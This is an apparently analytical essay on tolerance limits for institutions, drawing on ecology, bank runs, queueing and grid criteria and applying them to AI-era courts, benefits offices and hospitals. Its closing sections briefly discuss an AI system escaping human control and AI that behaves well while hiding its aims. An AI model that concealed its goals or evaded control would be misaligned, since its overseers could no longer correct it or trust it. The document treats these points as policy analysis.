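### Adaptation moves the limit

Ecologists have long studied limits that move. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) distinguishes stability, how quickly a system returns to its usual state, from resilience, how much change it can absorb while its basic relationships persist. A system can have one without the other. For example, Canadian forests that suffer outbreaks of spruce budworm, an insect whose caterpillars eat conifers, fluctuate a lot but survive.

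Before 1930, several fisheries in the Great Lakes produced large catches for a long time and then collapsed suddenly, and the fish didn't return to their earlier numbers when fishing eased. The years of good catches were poor evidence of how much fishing the lakes could take. Similarly, American federal courts have kept pace with self-represented cases so far, but that is weak evidence that they have capacity to spare.

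Holling proposed ways to measure resilience, but he thought they required far more knowledge of a system than anyone was likely to have. He preferred to design for events nobody had predicted, by keeping options open and preserving variety.

*Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (Woods, 2018) applies a related idea to organisations. Graceful extensibility is a system's ability to extend its capacity when a surprise pushes it past its normal range. An emergency room does this after a mass-casualty accident by finding extra resources and changing its priorities. A brittle organisation has little of this ability, so its performance collapses soon after it reaches the edge of its normal range.

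Suppose two offices each have ten caseworkers, receive 85 cases a week and can close 100. One can borrow five trained people at a day's notice, which would raise its capacity to 150. If arrivals jump to 130 a week, that office can keep up, while the other's backlog grows by 30 cases a week. Both were at 85% utilisation before the surge, so a manager could not have told from utilisation alone which was more vulnerable.

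Woods describes the boundaries of such systems as "uncertain and continually changing", but he insists that every system has them, because resources are finite. His view therefore leaves room for capacity calculations. He would compare the capacity an organisation has left, including what it could borrow, with what it will need for current and upcoming work. This is harder than calculating a utilisation figure, partly because staff often fill gaps informally and their managers may not know how much they rely on this. Borrowing from a neighbouring office also fails if that office is busy for the same reason, and a new way to write appeals that takes little effort could easily affect both offices in the same month.

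### Drift towards the edge

An institution that starts with a comfortable margin may not keep it. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, argues that staff look for ways to save effort while managers press them to save money. Both pressures tend to push an organisation towards the boundary of safe operation. Where there are several layers of protection, people can weaken one without any visible effect, so they have little reason to stop.

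One of Rasmussen's examples is the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people. He traces the accident to decisions in several departments and companies. Added equipment had made the ship less stable, trucks were often overloaded, there were too many passengers, and the crew was short of time. People who made one of these decisions couldn't easily see how much of the safety margin the others had already used.

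A simple example shows how this can erase an improvement. An office that can close 100 cases a week and receives 95 buys software that raises its capacity to 130, so utilisation falls from 95% to 73%. A year later, managers notice the idle time and cut a quarter of the staff. Capacity falls to 97.5 and utilisation rises to 97%. By the simplest queueing formula, the average case now takes two working days, up from one before the office bought the software.

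*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) describes a hospital that had used up its spare capacity. A patient could not leave the operating room because the recovery room was full. One recovery bed held a patient waiting for intensive care, the intensive care bed held a patient well enough for an ordinary ward, and the ward bed held a patient who was ready to go home but was waiting for a relative to drive them. Normally, each unit can absorb its neighbours' delays, but with no free bed anywhere, the wait for a ride home held up an operating room. The hospital stayed in this condition for about five weeks.

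In their account, the exact position of the safety boundary is uncertain, and only accidents reveal it clearly. If they are right, that is a serious problem for setting institutional limits in advance. But their account is probably too pessimistic about the parts of an institution that people can count. The hospital could have learned that it had no free beds without waiting for a patient to be harmed, but it would have been much harder to learn how many hurried discharges it could make before one killed someone.

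*Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduces the drift in simulation, which shows that the mechanism is coherent but not how common it is. Electric grids are a partial counterexample. Operators have strong financial reasons to use their spare line capacity, yet they mostly keep it because the N-1 criterion is binding and they have to check it every few minutes. Rasmussen recommends making the boundary visible to the people working near it, and warns that they may otherwise use up a wider margin. Writing rules to protect the margin can be slow, though, and he cites an estimate that American regulators typically need six to ten years to develop detailed safety rules.

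### When the limit depends on what people believe

A bank's tolerance for withdrawals depends on what its customers think other customers will do. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) develops the standard model of this, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) works through a small example.

One hundred people each deposit $1. The bank puts the $100 into loans that will eventually be worth $200 but would bring in only $100 if it called them in early. It promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early, and those who wait share whatever is left. If n people withdraw early, each person who waits gets

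2 × (100 − 1.28n) / (100 − n) dollars

Suppose 25 people urgently need money. If only they withdraw, everyone else gets $1.81 by waiting, which is better than the $1.28 from withdrawing. If 56 people withdraw, waiting still pays slightly more than $1.28. If 57 do, waiting pays $1.26, so a person who expects this should withdraw too. After 79 withdrawals, the bank has nothing left.

The same bank with the same loans can therefore survive or fail, depending on how many withdrawals people expect. If everyone expects about 25, there will be 25, but if everyone expects 60, everyone will try to withdraw. The threshold applies to the number people expect, so the bank can't tell how close it is to a run by counting the withdrawals so far. Diamond points out that a newspaper story could start a run even if many depositors knew the story was inaccurate, because they might expect others to act on it.

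In the model, the bank can prevent a run by announcing that it will stop paying after 25 early withdrawals. Patient depositors then know that $1.81 each will be waiting for them, so they have no reason to run. Deposit insurance has a similar effect. But a suspension works well only if the bank knows how many people need their money early. If the number turned out to be 35, ten people with urgent bills would get nothing that day.

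The threat of a suspension seems to have encouraged a run on American money market funds in March 2020, the opposite of its effect in the model. This is probably because depositors in the model know that the loans are sound and that they don't need their money yet, while the fund investors couldn't be sure of either. An announced limit can prevent a run or start one, depending on what people expect to happen after it takes effect.

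Athreya (2023), writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, used the model to explain that year's bank failures. The model fits only partly, because Silicon Valley Bank had real losses on its bonds and its depositors had good reason to worry. Public offices can also face something like a run. If people hear that a grant scheme will run out of money in March, many will apply in February, and the rumour may make the money run out sooner.

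### People who aim at the limit

Engineers can safely publish the speed a crash barrier can withstand, because nobody gains from hitting it at exactly that speed. But people often have a reason to aim for an institutional limit. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, and people who wanted to avoid these reports split their deposits into smaller amounts. Congress made this a crime in 1986.

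Suppose a planning office can process 1,000 objections a month and accepts at most 20 from each person. If it received no other objections, an attacker would need 51 supporters or false names to overload it. If it already receives 950 a month, three would be enough. An attacker who knows the office's workload can therefore attack when the fewest names are needed. The office could protect its staff by accepting only 1,000 objections in total, but the attacker could then use up the quota and shut out everyone else. Spare capacity costs more but avoids this problem.

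This conflicts with Rasmussen's advice to make boundaries visible. Managers can show staff how close they are to the limit without telling the public every day. But courts and agencies often have to publish their caseloads, so they should probably assume that a determined attacker knows the limit.

### Deciding what counts as failure

A court can measure how long its cases take, but someone has to decide how long is too long. In *R v Jordan* (2016), Canada's Supreme Court set ceilings of 18 months from charge to the end of the trial in provincial courts and 30 months in superior courts. If a case exceeds its ceiling, the judge normally has to end the prosecution unless there were exceptional circumstances. Because the consequences are serious, a court can treat the ceiling as a real limit when planning its work. But the judges split five to four over whether to have fixed ceilings, and a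 later court could change the numbers.

Road designers who set a safe speed and hospital managers who set a target for bed occupancy must decide how much risk to accept, but each can use a curve that shows one kind of harm. For courts and benefits offices, people also disagree about which harm to count. A court that gives every case five minutes will have no backlog but may decide cases badly, and a government that wants fewer benefit claims may not regard a long queue as a failure.

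### Early-warning signs and false alarms

Even if nobody can calculate where a limit is, it may be possible to notice when a system is getting close to it. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton et al., 2024) reviews methods that look for critical slowing down. It compares a system to a ball in a bowl. As the system approaches some kinds of tipping point, the bowl gets shallower and the ball takes longer to roll back after a push. In the data, each measurement becomes more similar to the one before, and the fluctuations tend to get larger.

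Queues slow down in a similar way, as the office with 100 extra cases showed. A manager can therefore estimate spare capacity from how long a backlog takes to clear. If 100 extra cases after a holiday take 20 weeks to clear, the office has room for about five more cases a week, provided arrivals were steady and nobody worked unusually fast to catch up.

Dakos and colleagues found that most early warnings performed well in most case studies they reviewed. But O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) point out in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* that most earlier research neglected systems that stayed stable, where false alarms can occur. They tested the methods on plankton records from nine lakes, with 44 series that led up to an abrupt change and 242 that did not. Most indicators did no better than chance. Few of the abrupt changes were of the kind the theory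 covers.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) found a similar result with honeybees in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. They used temperature records from ten colonies in northern Italy. Five had a heavy mite infestation and eventually collapsed, and the other five received treatment and survived. The expected signs often appeared, but they did so in the surviving colonies as well as the collapsing ones.

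An indicator's score here is how often it ranks a randomly chosen colony that later failed as more at risk than a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 50%. With daily temperatures, the variance scored 32% and the similarity between successive days 48%. A fall in the average temperature did better, at 57%, or 66% with readings every 20 minutes. Ten colonies are too few to trust these exact percentages, but Proverbio and colleagues also simulated colonies and found that a lasting, statistically significant warning took about 1,600 days of data, and a year was not enough.

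The theory predicts some of these failures. Dakos and colleagues note that a random shock can push a system past its tipping point without warning, and that the usual warning signs can also precede a smooth, harmless change. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that in complex systems the signs may appear only very close to the tipping point. When one system affects another, the second can tip without any warning even if the first gave one, according to *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025). Researchers can also tune an indicator until it detects past tipping points accurately and still get wrong answers about future ones, according to the same paper. For a court, the release of a better chatbot would be more like a sudden shock than a gradual approach to a limit.

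Even a good indicator will raise mostly false alarms if collapses are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 agencies will be overwhelmed this year, and an indicator flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It correctly flags 8 agencies and wrongly flags 198. If responding to an alarm always prevents the collapse, it is worthwhile only when the expense and side effects of the response amount to less than about 4% of the harm a collapse would do. Offering two weeks of overtime might meet that condition, but refusing new applications probably wouldn't. Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues (2026), in *From trends to optimized forecasts*, also stress the consequences of acting on a warning that may be wrong, and want warnings to cover a definite period so that people can check whether the warnings came true.

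### The dispute over planetary boundaries

Earth scientists have tried to set limits for the planet without waiting to see where it fails. In 2009, Johan Rockström and 28 colleagues proposed boundaries for nine processes, including climate change, species loss and freshwater use. Where they could, they estimated a range in which dangerous change might begin and put the boundary at the cautious end. For carbon dioxide the range was 350 to 550 parts per million, so they chose 350, a level the atmosphere had passed about 20 years earlier.

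In 2012, researchers at the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental think tank, objected that six of the nine processes have no known global threshold. For example, taking too much water from a river harms the region around it, and the harm can increase gradually. The ecologist William Schlesinger worried that people might tolerate slow damage as long as they were still below a boundary. Defenders reply that the boundaries are precautions, so they don't have to coincide with tipping points.

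The critics are right that the nine boundaries have very different foundations. The boundary for ocean acidification is based on a chemical threshold, since aragonite, a mineral in many shells and corals, tends to dissolve when its saturation in seawater falls below 1. The boundary is set at 80% of the average pre-industrial saturation, which leaves a margin for colder waters that would reach 1 first. The boundary for species loss was ten extinctions per million species a year, a provisional figure with no comparable threshold behind it. When both appear on the same diagram, they look equally well founded. A list of limits for public institutions would have the same problem unless it explained the basis for each number.

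### Which limits designers can rely on

A practical way to sort institutional limits is to ask what would have to change for each one to move.

Some limits would change only if people or physical equipment changed. These include the hours in a week, how fast a person can read, and how much current a power line can carry before it sags too far. They are firm enough to design around. An even firmer rule, because it is arithmetic, is that a backlog grows when more cases arrive than are completed and nobody leaves the queue.

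Other limits move when someone changes a budget, a law or a working method. Examples are the number of cases a court can close, the time allowed for a decision and the longest acceptable bank outage. These limits are still useful if someone keeps measuring them and has to justify any change. A court's capacity is partly fixed, because a judge can read only so many pages a day, and partly adjustable, because a government can appoint more judges. The speed of adjustment also matters. If it takes three years to appoint a judge, the number of judges is effectively fixed during a six-month surge in cases.

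A threshold that can move just because people change their minds is not a tolerance limit. There is no fixed amount of bad news that public trust can withstand, or fixed fall in share prices at which a market stops working. Regulators can still set a cap in such cases, but they need to base it on something measurable, such as how much cash a bank can raise in a day.

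## Applying tolerance limits to AI resilience

No published work appears to apply Vision Zero's tolerance method to AI resilience. *The Vision Zero Handbook* (Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues, 2023) has chapters on workplaces, fire, suicide, disease and waste, but automated vehicles are the only AI systems with their own chapter. A procedure for courts, agencies or hospitals therefore has to be assembled from the road, grid and office examples, and nobody has tried it on a real institution.

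It would have five steps:

| Step | Undivided road | Three power lines to a city | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name what must not fail | People survive a head-on crash without serious injury | The city keeps its supply | Applicants get a decision within half a week on average |
| Find the quantity that damages it | Delta-v | Power flowing through each line | Minutes of casework arriving each week |
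| Set the limit | About 60 km/h | 100 MW per line | What four of the five teams can finish |
| Cap the quantity | 80 km/h speed limit | 200 MW in total | 78 cases a week |
| Test it | Crash tests and speed checks | Remove each line from a computer model | Take one team off new cases for a month |

The first step has to be narrow, because nobody can calculate a limit for the whole benefits system. A manager can calculate how many cases an office can take before decisions are late.

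### The cap for the 100-case office

Suppose the office that can close 100 cases a week has five equal teams, and wants to keep its half-week average even if it loses any one of them. Four teams can close 80 cases a week. By the simplest queueing formula, the average case then takes 1 / (80 − arrivals) weeks, so

1 / (80 − arrivals) ≤ 0.5, which gives arrivals ≤ 78

If AI-written documents make each case take 25% longer, four teams can close only 64 cases a week and the cap falls to 62. A manager who counted only cases might leave the cap at 78. With all five teams working, the office would still just meet its half-week target, so nothing would look wrong. But if the office lost a team, its backlog would grow by 14 cases a week.

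Other assumptions matter less. Each row changes one thing from the original calculation:

| Change | Cap per week |
|---|---|
| None | 78 |
| One case in ten takes two and a half hours and the rest take ten minutes | 76 |
| 95% of cases, rather than the average case, must finish within half a week | 74 |
| Every case takes 25% longer | 62 |

The office should therefore put most of its effort into measuring minutes per case.

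The protection requires a lot of spare capacity. An office that receives 95 cases a week would need a normal capacity of about 121 to keep up after losing one of its five teams. With ten smaller teams it would need only 108, because losing one would remove less capacity.

The formula also describes an office that has long been short of a team. If the team returns after two weeks, an office with 95 arrivals has built up 30 extra cases, which it clears in about six weeks. Managers might accept that, much as grid operators let a line briefly exceed its normal rating.

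The office may not be able to enforce a cap. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to list what anyone controlling a system needs: a goal, a way to act, a way to observe the system's state, and a model of how it works. The office has a goal and a model, but it can observe its state only if staff record their time, and it can act only if it can turn work away or find more staff. A court usually has to accept every filing, so 78 would be the level at which it needs more judges.

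### A second limit for errors

An office can finish on time by rushing, so it needs a limit on errors too. The closest published counterpart to the whole procedure deals with this. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, considers patent offices, courts and journals, where anyone can submit work and a person has to review it. Careful review is possible only if

V × L ≤ C

where V is the number of submissions in a period, L the reviewer time each one needs, and C the reviewer time available. To find the limit, an institution would plot its error rate against daily workload for each type of task, and set the cap below the workload at which errors start to rise. It would also slip known errors into the work from time to time to see whether reviewers still catch them.

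The plot would serve the same purpose as an injury risk curve. The office would need records of its own mistakes, but it wouldn't have to wait for an AI incident. Some evidence suggests that such a curve exists. When American patent examiners are promoted and get fewer hours per application, they search less, approve more applications, and approve weaker patents. Still, Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis. In a court, an appeal may also take years to reveal a mistake, so the curve would describe an older workload.

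The cap also has to hold as workload grows. Naito calculates that if workload grows by 30% a year, doubling capacity delays overload by only 2.6 years. Slowing the growth helps more. In Naito's simulations, limiting submissions per verified person and adding hurdles for unusually long submissions delayed overload by a median of three years compared with hiring alone. That figure depends on assumed ranges, and most of the simulated advantage disappears if applicants learn to get around the length measure within about six years. The limit on submissions alone is more robust, at least where volume grows quickly and running the limit takes no money from hiring.

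### Losing an AI provider

An office that relies on AI can lose its AI provider as well as a team. Suppose the software that raised the 100-case office's capacity to 130 comes from a single provider. Losing a team would leave capacity for 104 cases, and losing the provider would leave capacity for 100. The N-1 criterion is based on the worst single loss, so the cap is 100 − 2 = 98, and the office can safely accept its usual 95 cases.

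If managers then cut a quarter of the staff, normal capacity falls to 97.5, which is still enough for 95 cases. But without the software, the remaining staff could close only 75, so the cap falls to 73.

| Length of outage | Extra cases when service returns | Time to clear them |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 4 | 1.6 weeks |
| One week | 20 | 8 weeks |
| Four weeks | 80 | 32 weeks |

In this example, the office became vulnerable when it gave up the people who could work without the software, not when it bought the software. The true figure could be worse than 75, because staff who have used the software for two years may be slow at the old method.

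As with the bank's payment checks, a tested and independent second provider would let the office keep the smaller staff. But if neighbouring offices all rely on one provider, they lose capacity at the same time when it fails and can't lend each other staff. A limit for each office therefore misses part of the risk. A regulator might also need to limit how much of a sector's work depends on one provider.

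Discussing companies that deploy AI agents, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that society becomes more susceptible to a technology's failure when that technology becomes part of critical infrastructure. The dependence can also be indirect. After Hurricane Sandy in 2012, New York's airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

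### Patching before attackers arrive

A car is safe near a pedestrian if it can stop in time. Similarly, a software flaw does little harm if everyone installs the fix before attackers can use the flaw. Suppose a hospital takes six days to test and install a fix, and attackers need five days to work out how to exploit the flaw, so the hospital is exposed for one day. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the hospital is exposed for five days, even though its staff work as fast as before.

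The number of fixes may rise too. An IT department that can install 50 fixes a week and receives 30 has spare capacity. If the number it receives doubled, as curl's flaw reports roughly did in 2026, the department would fall behind by ten fixes a week.

Software makers may have a head start on attackers, because some of the most capable models are available only through companies that can restrict who uses them. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that models anyone can download lag the best closed ones in cybersecurity by six to seven months. Suppose a software maker uses a closed model to find 300 flaws in its products, and attackers can download an equally capable model 26 weeks later. If customers take four weeks to install fixes, the maker has 22 weeks to fix the flaws, or about 14 a week. At ten a week, 80 flaws would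 still be open on customers' systems after 26 weeks. The head start could be shorter, because attackers may get access to a closed model through deception or theft.

No authority can set a limit on attackers, so defenders have to reduce their own exposure. A hospital can take a vulnerable system off the internet until someone fixes it, much as a driver slows down in fog. It can also divide its network so that a break-in reaches only part of it, and keep offline backups, both of which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists.

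A hospital would do better to base its tolerance limit on how many hours it can treat patients safely without its records than on how fast attackers move. Attackers' speed changes with each new AI model, while the number of hours changes much more slowly. The hospital should then test whether it can restore a clean backup within that limit. It should still install fixes quickly, because that makes it less likely to need the backup.

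AI can also speed up defence. Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws, reportedly stopped an attempt to exploit one in 2025. But according to the same report, tools for finding flaws can also help attackers, so it is hard to predict whether better tools will lengthen or shorten the hospital's exposure.

### Frameworks that don't define "enough"

Existing work on AI resilience has done more to identify useful measures than to establish how much of each a country needs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts measures by whether they help a society resist, absorb, recover from or adapt to a shock, and finds little evidence on how well any of them works for AI.

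*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measurement. It groups indicators under three headings. Vulnerability covers background conditions such as reliance on digital services. Coping capacity includes emergency services and how quickly people install software fixes. Adaptive capacity covers longer-term policies such as training more security staff. The aim is to assess a country before a shock, when there is little data on past ones.

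A trial of the method on Australia, using public data, found specific gaps in areas such as medical stockpiles and the number of government bodies that met core cybersecurity requirements. But the trial could not show whether Australia was resilient enough, because it had no baseline for adequate resilience and no scores for other countries. Many of its sources were rankings, and a country can rank first while being badly prepared.

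Tolerance limits could supply the missing baseline for some indicators. For example, a government could measure the share of hospitals that can restore their records before patients come to harm. This would be more informative than knowing that 80% of hospitals keep offline backups, which doesn't show whether that is enough. Other indicators, such as the quality of a country's democracy, have no comparable limit, so a ranking may be the best available measure.

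Simons and colleagues adapted the framework to companies that deploy AI agents and tried it on Microsoft's public documents. They ask, for example, whether a company gives customers tools to detect a failure and help recovering from it. Public documents can show what a company offers, but not whether customers could keep working if its agents stopped.

System safety, the engineering field that Dobbe draws on, is closer to Vision Zero. It defines a hazard as a state the system should never be in, because an accident will follow if conditions turn bad. Designers write constraints that keep the system out of that state. Dobbe's example is a 2016 crash in Florida that killed a Tesla driver when a truck crossed the highway and neither he nor the car's driver-assistance system braked. One possible constraint is to allow driver assistance only where its errors can't create a hazard. On a motorway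 with no crossings, failing to recognise a crossing truck would matter much less.

A tolerance limit is a numerical constraint, and people in this field have reasons to be wary of numbers. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns about standards that are easy to game and safety rituals that nobody has shown to reduce risk. An office that reported 78 cases a week while its staff rushed every decision would be an example. The error limit and the month without one team are meant to catch this, but they help only if someone acts on the results.

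### Hazards nobody has listed

The five steps only work for a danger that someone has already thought of. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly by using a system that classified people by risk. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. A cap on the office's workload would not have prevented this, because the harm came from wrong decisions, not late ones.

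Incident reports can reveal such hazards. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that critical services stay safe because people can report, contest and recover from errors, and that AI could weaken those abilities. Gandhi and colleagues also want incident monitoring, partly to learn which indicators matter.

This is a good argument for collecting incidents, but not for using incident counts to decide which agency to protect first. The AI Incident Database, for example, gets its cases from news reports, so it over-represents incidents that journalists notice.

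### Who has to wait

Caps can keep out people with good claims. Naito replies that the right to submit something doesn't include the right to have it processed immediately. Hospitals, for example, treat the most urgent patients first. An overloaded office already rations its attention through delays and careless review, and an explicit cap at least makes that rationing visible, so people can challenge it.

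The reply works better for patents than for benefits. A patent office can protect an inventor's rights by recording the filing date, but recording the date of a benefits claim doesn't help someone who needs the money for this month's rent. Naito accepts that limits per person would be much harder to justify for courts, where access is a right, and that urgent cases need exemptions. Even patent applicants have resisted such limits. In 2007 the US patent office adopted a rule limiting the number of claims in an application, and withdrew it in 2009 after a legal challenge.

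Rationing could be extensive. In the median simulation, half of all demand exceeds capacity after ten years even with Naito's full set of controls, compared with 82% if the institution only hires more reviewers. For services that people depend on, the cap is therefore easiest to defend as a trigger for adding capacity, with limits on applications as a last resort.

### When no level is tolerable

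Some events would exceed any institution's limit. A hospital can prepare for a week without computers, but a sufficiently deadly engineered pandemic would overwhelm it no matter how many spare beds it had. Road designers handle such cases by ruling out the crash, as when Rizzi and colleagues accepted no collision with a pedestrian at any speed. The equivalent for an engineered pandemic is to prevent it at the source, for example by having DNA suppliers screen orders for dangerous sequences.

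AI companies already apply some caps at the source. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists the rate limits that Anthropic and OpenAI place on customers. Anthropic, for example, allows an organisation 300 creation requests a minute on its service for managed AI agents. If each request led to one benefits application, a single customer could use up the office's weekly cap in 16 seconds. To protect the office, a cap would have to be based on how many applications the office can handle.

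Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, gives a reason to think developers could do this in advance. In the study, AI agents competed for a limited resource. Whether more sophisticated agents improved or worsened outcomes depended on the ratio of capacity to the number of agents, which is known before release. The populations were small, though, so the result may not apply to millions of agents using public services.

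*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a more ambitious measure, limiting how much agency an AI system may have, similar to emission standards. Regulators would first need a reliable way to measure agency and some evidence of how harm rises with it. Without that evidence, the limit would be set by convention, like the trigger levels in stock markets. That may still be better than no limit when the possible harm is extreme.

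Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, doubts that prevention at the source can work if it means making the model itself safe. The same model can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, so safety has to be designed into the whole system around it.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) identifies a part of the problem that tolerance limits do fit. To stop an AI system that had escaped human control, a government might have to shut down critical infrastructure, which would itself cause harm. Hospitals and water companies could work out in advance how long they can manage without data centres or the internet, much as banks set impact tolerances. Governments would then know how long a shutdown could last before it became dangerous.

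In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue for putting resilience first. They reject policies that limit who can have powerful AI, such as licences and bans on downloadable models. They think these policies are too hard to enforce, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and that concentrating AI in a few companies creates single points of failure. If a sector has three equal, independent providers, losing one removes a third of the service, compared with a tenth if it has ten.

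Epoch AI's estimate supports their point about enforcement, since a lead of six or seven months gives governments little time to rely on restricted access. Their reasons for discounting a catastrophe are weaker. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative, partly because an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone trusted it with serious decisions. But leading developers already use AI to write most of their code and to help oversee other models, so that kind of trust can come quickly. A system that behaves well in minor tasks might also be hiding its aims, which the essay treats as an engineering problem developers can solve.

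Narayanan and Kapoor separate measures that help in any future from those that could backfire if AI became superintelligent. The first group includes early-warning systems, incident reporting and better defences, and an office's spare capacity would belong there too. The second includes releasing powerful models for anyone to download. They recommend pursuing the second group cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government can't recall a model once people have copied it.
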